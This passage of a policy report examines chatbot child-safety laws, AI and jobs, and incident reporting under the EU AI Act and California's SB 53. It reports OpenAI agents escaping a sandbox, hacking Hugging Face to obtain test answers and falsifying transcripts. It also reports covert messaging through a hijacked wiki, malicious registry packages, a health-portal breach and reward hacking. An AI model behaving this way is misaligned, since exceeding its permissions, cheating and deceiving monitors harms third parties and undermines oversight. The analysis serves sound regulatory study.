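| Crisis response | Refer a child to a crisis service; if there is a credible and imminent threat, alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a helpline | Public prosecutors; a harmed child |
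| Default limits | Turn off push notifications and, with some exceptions, memory of past conversations; limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this | Public prosecutors; a harmed child |
| Chatbot's behaviour | Take reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be sentient, encouraging emotional reliance and excessive flattery | Public prosecutors; a harmed child |
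| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that; companies with yearly revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032 | Public prosecutors |

Most of these duties start in July 2027. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child can recover actual damages, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. The statute does not let a child or parent sue an operator for skipping the risk assessment or doing it badly.

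SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hourly reminder to take a break. California statutes normally take effect on the January 1 after they are signed, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion. As written, the law seems to make neither the old reminder nor its replacement mandatory in the first half of 2027.

The influence test is less conclusive for this law than for SB 243. Much more research was available, and committee staff used it. The Assembly committee's analysis cites OpenAI's estimate, as reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, that about 560,000 users a week may show signs of psychosis or mania. It also cites a psychiatrist's report of treating 15 such patients and accounts of wrongful-death suits. But the estimate does not separate minors, the only people the bill protects, from adults. A legislator could conclude from it that chatbots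 can be dangerous, but could not tell how many children were at risk.

The Senate's staff relied on even older evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), written in January for a bill to tighten SB 243, reprinted the 2024 passage about testers growing attached to GPT-4o. The committee printed it again in April for SB 1119, though OpenAI had by then published estimates based on its actual users. Staff seem to have copied the quotation from one analysis to the next. A finding can become standard background for a legislature this way and remain so after better evidence has appeared.

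The June draft would have prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses, a ban that fits the research well. To explain the danger, the Assembly committee cited a study by Stanford computer scientists, published in *Science* in March. The study found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single sycophantic exchange made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, and users came to trust the flattering system more. None of this came from a developer's disclosure, although OpenAI's withdrawn update had helped make sycophancy a familiar subject.

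Some other provisions resemble rules that OpenAI already had. OpenAI wrote in its letter that its rules for users under 18 prohibit romantic engagement, encouraging emotional dependence, and claims that ChatGPT is human or sentient. The statute restricts all of these. At least one restriction has another documented source, so the resemblance doesn't establish that legislators copied OpenAI. Two children's groups had asked for language from a New York bill, and the Assembly committee suggested that the bill's author consider it to prohibit simulated intimacy more clearly. The resemblance does suggest that parts of the law were easy for OpenAI to accept.

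Changes to the bill also reduced how much the public will learn from it. The June version required yearly audits and sent every full report to the Attorney General, who would have published yearly findings and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. Under the final version, the Attorney General receives a summary and can obtain the full report only for cause. The company posts a high-level summary on its website, and the provisions for researchers and yearly public findings are gone. Industry pressure may not explain all of these changes, since Oakland Privacy, a group that wanted the bill to cover adults as well, had recommended audits every two years.

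SB 1119 will still require a lot of research on harm. Operators must summarise the results of any tests for each kind of harm the law covers and cite the research they consulted. If they used only publicly available tests, they must justify not doing more. These rules partly address a problem that Reuel and colleagues' interviewees described, that companies do evaluations only when something forces them to. But operators do not have to publish the assessment. The audit rule also creates a perverse incentive to find no increase in risk to children, because an operator whose own assessment shows an increase must commission an extra audit before releasing a major change.

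California would very probably have passed such a law without any developer's research. Daily Journal reported that supporters of the 2025 bills had cited the Raine case, and Newsday attributed the surge of concern to news reports and lawsuits about chatbots' conversations with young users. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies with a long list of examples from parents. Without that research, however, the law would probably have been narrower. Lawsuits over suicide lead naturally to crisis protocols, but they do less to explain a ban on flattery, which can do harm in conversations where nobody is in crisis.

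### Chatbot laws elsewhere

JCOTS counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which governors had signed 16 by the end of July. SB 1119 came too late to be included. Most of the bills require regular notices that the chatbot is not human, protocols for users in crisis, yearly reports, and stricter protection for minors, and they ban chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals. State attorneys general usually enforce these provisions. JCOTS warns that their offices are often understaffed and that no technical agency exists to define phrases like "reasonable efforts."

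The sixteen new laws are not all separate examples of research influencing policy. JCOTS names seven states, including Colorado, Georgia and Washington, whose proposals follow California's SB 243, and their legislators could copy a duty without reading the evidence behind it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that New York had enacted similar provisions before California, earlier in 2025. New York's law requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts.

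Federal politics is also part of the reason for the focus on children. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. According to JCOTS, several states focused on minors because of that exception. The evidence alone would not have led them to do so, since JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors and described the scientific evidence on minors as limited.

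JCOTS found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but recommended legislation anyway. Its main reason was the history of social media, where voluntary commitments had mostly failed and a lack of public data had delayed action. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the law to produce research that is usually expected to come first. Virginia's legislature referred two chatbot bills to JCOTS for study during the 2026 session, but the state has not yet acted on the recommendation.

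In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and Elon Musk's AI company to describe what they had done, if anything, to evaluate the safety of their companion chatbots and limit the effects on children. The FTC was in effect asking for the companies' research on harm. JCOTS's survey of the field eleven months later records the orders but no report, penalty or rule arising from them.

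Congress has not passed a chatbot law. The House has passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which would require notices, crisis resources and break reminders for minors. Another bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would impose similar duties and commission a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also block states from passing laws on the same matters, regardless of the study's findings.

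The EU AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The EU adopted this requirement in June 2024, two months before OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card, so OpenAI's research on attachment could not have prompted it. The Act has no equivalent of California's crisis protocols or time limits for children.

### Jobs: research, warnings and an executive order

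Developers have studied chatbots' effects on work for longer than they have studied emotional dependence. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. They counted a task as affected if a model could substantially reduce the time it takes. An employer might respond by dismissing people, producing more with the same staff, or doing neither. In February 2025 Anthropic began publishing its Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by the occupational task they resemble. The first edition classed 57% of use as helping a person with a task and 43% as carrying out the task for them.

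Neither method measures job loss. If Claude writes a market report, the user might be an analyst saving time or a manager who has decided not to hire an analyst, and the conversation would look much the same. Executives at AI developers have made claims that go beyond their companies' research. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a forecast that no study of Claude's users could have confirmed.

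California's main response came a year later, when Newsom signed *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) on May 21, 2026. The order gave state agencies 90 days to review academic research on AI and the labour market, including possible early signs of disruption, and to launch a public dashboard of AI's effects on employment. The state's labour agency had 180 days, until November 17, to recommend changes to California's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. That law requires employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, according to StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom signs executive order to prepare workforce for AI disruption* (2026). The order also calls for reviews of severance pay, retraining and what unions have negotiated about new technology.

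The order assigns mandatory tasks only to state agencies. For the dashboard, the employment department "may consult with leading AI labs that have published related data", but the order does not require the department to consult them or the labs to respond. The order also states that it creates no legally enforceable rights against anyone. These limits exist partly because a governor can direct state agencies but generally needs the legislature to create a new duty for private companies.

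On the influence test, the developers' studies came before the order, but the order's opening statements cite no study of AI and jobs. The strongest link is the order's wording on the dashboard, which implies that AI companies hold useful data. This is a real but small effect of publication. Even if no lab had published anything, the department could have built the dashboard from unemployment insurance claims, the source named in the order.

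Those claims and the layoff notices may also miss an important part of the harm, because both depend on somebody losing a job. If employers respond to AI by not hiring, they have no layoff to announce, and a graduate who has never worked usually can't claim unemployment insurance. A stronger notice law would help workers who are dismissed in large groups, but it would not reveal entry-level jobs that disappeared before anyone was hired.

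California passed one binding law on AI at work in 2026. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. WilmerHale reports that the state's labour federation sponsored it and that the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. The duty falls on employers, including those that only buy the software, and covers how they make these decisions. An employer could replace half its staff with AI and still comply with this provision, as long as a person takes a real part in choosing whom to dismiss.

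### Why chatbots produced duties and jobs produced studies

A chatbot's part in a harm is unusually easy to see because a transcript shows what the user wrote and what the chatbot replied. A parent can read it aloud to a committee. People may still argue about whether the reply caused a death, but they know which company's product wrote it. AI's part in job losses is harder to see. When a company dismisses 200 people, the AI developer is at least one step removed, because the employer made the decision. The employer may have had several reasons, such as falling sales or high interest rates, and may prefer to blame AI or to avoid mentioning it.

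Legislators also had an obvious remedy for chatbots. Large developers already referred suicidal users to crisis lines, so a law could make this practice a duty at modest cost. It is much less clear what duty a developer should have towards someone whose employer uses its model to do their job. A developer can still sell a chatbot after making it less flattering, but it cannot easily make a model less able to do paid work, because business customers are paying for that ability. More plausible measures, such as a tax, longer notice periods or better unemployment benefits, fall on employers or the state, and legislators would need to know roughly how many jobs were at stake before designing them. More study is therefore a reasonable response, provided that somebody uses the results.

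The politics differed as well. Protecting children brought together parents, doctors, both parties and eventually OpenAI, while SB 947 set unions against business.

Legislators did not follow the research on chatbots closely, so stronger research there does not explain the difference. The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT and most other research on dependence studied adults, but California's limits on flattery, emotional reliance and hours of use are for children. An adult who depends on a chatbot is entitled to a crisis referral after mentioning suicide, and to a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would mistake it for one.

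## What must a developer report to a government?

The EU AI Act and SB 53 require developers to tell a government about certain harmful incidents, even if nobody outside the company knows of them. Whether a developer has to report depends mostly on how each law defines an incident. Both definitions centre on severe events, such as a death, so they may not cover the many social harms that build up gradually without one.

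### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to monitor and record serious incidents. They must report the "relevant information" about each one "without undue delay", together with any steps that could correct the problem. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

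An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these outcomes:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to require a report, even if the AI system contributed to it only indirectly. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised. The definition also omits hacking, which is strange because the law covers models that can hack.

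*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) traces the omission to the Act's history. EU legislators first wrote rules for AI *systems*, meaning products set up for a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they added duties for developers of the general-purpose *models* inside such products. They did not update the definition of a serious incident, which still refers only to systems.

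The European Commission has tried to fill the gap through its guidelines on general-purpose models, which interpret serious incidents as including "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". These include breaches such as cyberattacks and *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of a secure environment. Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice similarly requires developers that have signed the Code to report if their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach.

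Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. But only the Commission enforces these duties, and it has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code. A signatory therefore has good reason to treat Measure 9.3 much like law.

The Code also defines "without undue delay" in days. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the deadlines as five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers may worry that a prompt report will be used against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

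### Critical safety incidents under SB 53

California's SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

| Event | What must result from it |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
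| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No injury, but the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

These conditions exclude some alarming events. *Recommended Amendments to California’s AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, gives the example of a foreign state stealing a model's weights. Under the current definition, the developer would often not have to report the theft, because the theft itself injures nobody.

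According to the law firm Goodwin, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, although an outsider would rarely know that a model had deceived its developer.

The report can be very short. The developer must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, and a "short and plain" description, and must say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to say what caused the incident or how it will prevent another. LawAI notes that SB 53 gives the Office no power to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

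SB 53 also requires some reporting when nothing has gone wrong. Every three months, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must send the Office summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Internal use matters because developers often have models more powerful than the ones they sell, and may run them with fewer safeguards.

The weakness of this duty is that the word "any" limits it to assessments that a developer decides to carry out, so a developer that looks less closely at its internal risks will have less to report. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details. LawAI adds that the statute does not authorise the Office to share these summaries with anyone, though the Office can pass incident reports to other parts of government.

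New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. New York sets a different deadline of 72 hours, according to FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*. FoxxeLabs considers this more demanding than the European rules, which is true only of speed, because events outside New York's definition have no deadline.

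### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and was running them in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models could install software packages only through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, exploited it, and moved through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

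The models then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and further unknown flaws to get into its production database and obtain the solutions. They also entered four accounts on other services using login details they had found exposed online. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, and OpenAI believes they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

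Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI's staff contacted the company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on July 9, and a more capable prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the AI Office?

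OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but the exact date is unclear. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission of incidents before they became public. If the quotation is accurate and the official was referring to OpenAI's own announcement, the AI Office knew by July 21.

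OpenAI probably had no duty to report based on the wording of the Act alone. Nobody died or fell ill. EU law does not currently treat Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and no serious breach of fundamental rights has come to light. The models arguably harmed Hugging Face's property, but Bastians and Herbosch explain that "property" in this definition appears to mean physical objects.

The Commission's guidelines provide a stronger case for a duty to report, though their wording is awkward. A breach "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" sounds like an attack on a developer, but here the developer's models attacked somebody else. Bastians and Herbosch reply that the guidelines cannot be only about attacks by outsiders, because a model that exfiltrates itself is also the one acting. The Code is clearer because its test is whether the model's involvement led to a breach,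 even if the model was not the victim.

The breach was also serious by most standards. It involved about 1,200 *agents*, or copies of the models working on tasks by themselves, and some 700 took part in the attack. They got around barriers meant to keep them apart, and some falsified the transcripts of their activity.

The Act may not have applied to the test at all. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty for this reason.

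The exemption does not cover testing in the real world, but it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems (MLex, 2026). OpenAI could argue that it never chose to test in the real world, while a regulator could respond that its models still broke into a real company. Lawyers still disagree about how far the Act reaches. The AI Office has formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

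Bastians and Herbosch argue that OpenAI may have had to report the incident despite the exemption, because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. Sol went on sale after the incident had begun but before the models compromised Hugging Face, and an incident can be reportable even if the model on the market led to it only indirectly. OpenAI would then also have had to describe the prototype, because a report that left out the model mainly responsible would hardly contain the "relevant information".

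This argument is plausible, but it depends on an accident of timing. If OpenAI had tested only the prototype, or had planned to release Sol a month later, the case for a duty would have been much weaker, even though the danger to Hugging Face would have been the same.

OpenAI had good reasons to report without settling any of this. It had signed the Code, which contains the clearest version of the duty. The Commission's power to fine developers was about to take effect, on August 2, and a report would not count as an admission. Staying silent would also have achieved little, since Hugging Face had already gone public and would probably have kept investigating until it found out whose models they were.

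### Why California may not have required a report

California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which rules out weight theft, loss of control and catastrophic harm, leaving only deception. Arnold and Llerena say an incident must meet three conditions to fall into this category.

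The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified transcripts that have since emerged make it easier to show that this condition was met.

To be reportable under SB 53, the deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion when it says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was trying to measure hacking, not deception, and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

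The last condition, that the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The models broke into a company's database to cheat on a test, which is far less serious than killing 50 people or causing a billion dollars of damage. One could argue that models able to escape a sandbox and hack an outside company are closer to doing such things than anyone had thought. But Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI capabilities raise the possible consequences in a similar way. They also object that the rule makes reporting depend on how much risk an incident reveals, when a state often needs the details in a report to judge that.

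SB 53 covers only incidents that involve a *frontier model*, which it defines as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype both qualify, and LawAI found no public data that settles the question for the prototype. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build very capable models below the threshold.

Even if SB 53 had applied, California might not have learned much. OpenAI later investigated why its agents had behaved as they did and found that training may have encouraged the behavior, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to access the original, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. This finding is probably more useful to a regulator than the date of the breach,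 but a developer could leave it out of a "short and plain" description.

California could also have learned something from OpenAI's next quarterly summary if OpenAI had assessed the breach as a catastrophic risk from internal use. The public would not have seen that summary.

According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. Hugging Face said it had reported the breach to law enforcement.

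KQED contrasts this with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose breaches. If the models had taken customers' data, Hugging Face might have had to tell the public it had been hacked, but OpenAI had no clear duty to say that its models did it.

### Three incidents that emerged later

The Hugging Face breach was the most serious of OpenAI's known incidents at the time, and somebody else had already made it public. Three others remained largely unknown for longer:

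| Incident | What OpenAI's agents did | When authorities heard |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring 2026 | Took over a dormant website for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts | OpenAI sent the AI Office a report on an undisclosed date, according to The Next Web; Euractiv says that it did not report |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Flooded a public registry of software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | The AI Office had received no formal report by mid-September |
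| Australian health portal, June 2026 | Breached a government portal for Medicare data | The Australian government heard in September; OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office |

Independent security researchers exposed the RubyGems incident in September, four months after it happened. A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

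OpenAI may have had a defensible case for not reporting. Flooding a registry with packages is a nuisance, but not obviously a serious cybersecurity breach. Stealing credentials would be closer to one. But OpenAI holds most of the evidence and decides which description is right before the AI Office hears anything. The duty to report already applied in May, though the Commission could not yet impose fines.

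The Australian case shows a different gap, the delay before a government learns of a breach. Information Age (2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, reports that the government learned of a June breach only in September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Under either law, a report would have gone to another government. EU developers report to the AI Office, which can share information with other countries if they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. Reports under California's SB 53 go to the state. Neither law's reporting duty requires the developer to warn the victim. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since the direct effects were minor.

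The German wiki case is harder to judge because the accounts conflict. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had confirmed the filing but would not give its date. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before saying anything in public. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage, so it isn't clear which of the Code's deadlines, if any, applied.

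A reporting duty works only if the developer notices the incident. Outside researchers found the wiki incident, which none of the monitoring in place had caught. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report. LawAI proposes also requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

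The reporting rules are also weak on warning signs. Bastians and Herbosch think developers should have to report a near miss if it reveals a material increase in the systemic risk a model poses, but the EU rules do not make this clear. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires actual harm. As a result, governments may hear about a breach but not about earlier behaviour that, if reported, could have helped to prevent it. After the Hugging Face breach, California's governor ordered officials to recommend a broader definition.

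### Which social harms would trigger a report?

The incidents above involve computers breaking into other computers, which is the kind of event that the Commission's guidelines now cover. Social harms fit the definitions less neatly. Courts have yet to settle what either definition means, so these answers rest on the wording alone:

| Case | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A user dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it | Probably yes | Probably no |
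| A user enters hospital with psychosis after a chatbot confirmed their delusions | Arguably, as serious harm to health | Probably no |
| An employer's AI tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | No |
| A company lawfully replaces 10,000 employees with AI | No | No |
| A developer's study finds widespread emotional dependence | Probably no | No |

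Suicide is the clearest case for reporting under the EU AI Act, because one death is enough and its link to the AI system can be indirect. The developer could still dispute that link, since someone who was already suicidal might have died without the chatbot. The Act does not specify how strong the evidence must be before a developer has to report. But a developer that waits until causation is certain will almost never report a suicide, which would defeat much of the purpose of including deaths.

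SB 53, California's main AI safety law, probably doesn't treat the same death as a critical safety incident, even though this kind of death led California to pass SB 243 and SB 1119. The chatbot did not deceive its developer, nobody stole the model's weights, and one death is far too few to count as a catastrophe. A family could argue that the developer had lost control of a chatbot that acted against its safety training. That argument seems weak, because the developer could still correct the chatbot or withdraw it.

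Psychosis is a harder case in Europe because the developer may never learn that a user was seriously harmed. The Act refers to a person's health without limiting it to physical health, and a stay in hospital is good evidence that the harm was serious. But a transcript might show a user's delusions growing without showing that the user stopped writing because they were taken to hospital. Developers often learn about such cases from families, journalists or lawyers, and by then a report would give the AI Office little information that it could not find elsewhere.

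Discrimination could fall under the clause on fundamental rights. If an employer uses a general-purpose model to sort job applications and it rejects people because of their ethnicity, this may breach EU law on equal treatment. But to report this, the model's developer would need to know how the employer had used it, and the employer has little reason to volunteer that information.

Job losses do not fit any of the categories. A lawful dismissal is not an injury, and it does not breach a fundamental right merely because software took over the work. Even if AI caused a recession, the developers would have no incident to report under either definition.

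### Why a study is not an incident

The hypothetical study described earlier, in which one user in 200 became more dependent on a chatbot, would probably not trigger a report under the EU AI Act. It describes a pattern among 40,000 people, not a specific incident. The chatbot also did not malfunction, because the developer chose to give it a memory and a warm manner. Dependence is not necessarily serious harm to health, even when it causes distress.

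A lawyer could argue that each of the 200 or so dependent users suffered a separate incident. This might work for the worst cases, but an anonymised study may not reveal which users became seriously ill or whether the chatbot caused their illness. At the same rate, a chatbot with 800 million users would have four million dependent ones, and the developer would still have no clear duty to report the finding, although a single death could create a duty to report.

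The developers' published research would probably not have triggered a report either. OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning but did not establish that ChatGPT harmed any of them. Sharma and colleagues came closer to documenting harm, finding signs that some Claude users had acted on false beliefs, but a person can do that without suffering any of the outcomes the Act lists.

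Widespread dependence could count as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act, so a developer could have a duty to reduce it but no duty to file an incident report about the study that revealed it.

The EU has a separate incident-reporting duty for *high-risk AI systems*, which include some tools used in areas such as hiring. One stated aim of the European Commission's draft guidance on that duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is to help authorities identify potentially harmful patterns early. Authorities are supposed to find these patterns by comparing reports of individual incidents. Yet a developer that has already found such a pattern in its own data may not be required to report it.

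Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* raises a related objection, that the draft focuses on single events with a single cause and overlooks harm that accumulates over many occurrences. The article is mainly concerned with AI systems interacting with one another. But a chatbot that reassures a user a thousand times, until the user stops confiding in anyone else, poses much the same difficulty, because no single reply would count as a serious incident.

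Bastians and Herbosch propose that developers report whenever one of the systemic risks named in the Code materialises or increases materially. Harmful manipulation is among those risks. A developer might then have to report a study like Sharma and colleagues' if it showed that a new model distorted users' beliefs far more often than the previous one. It would still be unclear whether developers had to report dependence, since a chatbot can make people dependent on it without obviously manipulating them.

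SB 53 requires developers to report research in quarterly summaries, without waiting for an incident. Legislators could extend this approach to social harm by requiring regular summaries of what developers have found about dependence or self-harm. They would also need to require some minimum research. Otherwise, as with the existing summaries, a developer could avoid an awkward report by not doing the study.

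Under current EU rules, a study might still reach the AI Office indirectly. Suppose a dependent user dies and the developer files a report. The report must include the relevant information about the incident, and a study that explains how the chatbot fosters dependence arguably qualifies, much as OpenAI's unreleased prototype did in the Hugging Face case. The AI Office would then learn about the danger only after the death.

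## Are developers' published safety promises binding?

Developers publish safety frameworks, advertise protections for teenagers and sign pledges at the White House. Most of these promises are company policy, which the company can change or drop. A promise gains legal force if a statute requires the company to keep it, if a false statement about it counts as deceiving consumers or investors, or if the company signs an enforceable agreement that includes it. All three can now apply to OpenAI in California.

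### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

California law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could be dangerous, the safeguards it applies above them, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses internally. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

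A developer can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification. A developer could relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later, still within the 30 days. Whether it had broken its framework in the meantime would depend on whether a court applied the published version or the revised one.

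SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so on the statute's wording, it does not protect a developer that sincerely misreads its framework and leaves out a required safeguard.

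The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". In *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden note that the bill creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. A developer could therefore owe a penalty for skipping a promised test even if nobody was harmed, but owe nothing under SB 53 for great damage done by a model it released after following its framework exactly.

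The statutory framework covers only catastrophic risks, so it does not include OpenAI's commitment to test later models for emotional reliance. If OpenAI dropped the tests, California probably could not use SB 53 to make it resume them.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will similarly require developers to publish a framework. The EU has more control over the content because developers that sign the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

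### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

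*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that these safeguards are meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project believes that a "high" cybersecurity rating is enough to require them. OpenAI says, as it did in the system card published with the model, that they are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework itself was "ambiguous" and said that the system card was meant to clarify it.

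Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated it in "proxy evaluations", tests that stand in for a direct measurement, and that its internal experts agreed. But it said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the Attorney General sued, the state might have to prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI said it could not definitively measure.

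Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

Johnston makes the strongest point against OpenAI. If the company had noticed the ambiguity in time, it could have amended the framework before the release and explained why. When a company clarifies a rule in the same document that announces a model's release, people may suspect that it chose the interpretation to suit the model. But people often write ambiguous rules by accident, and a court may be reluctant to penalise a company for choosing one of two reasonable readings.

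OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, the office appeared to have taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The state has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but mainly under older laws.

### How much do the frameworks promise?

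If a developer's safety framework is weak, a duty to follow it requires little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

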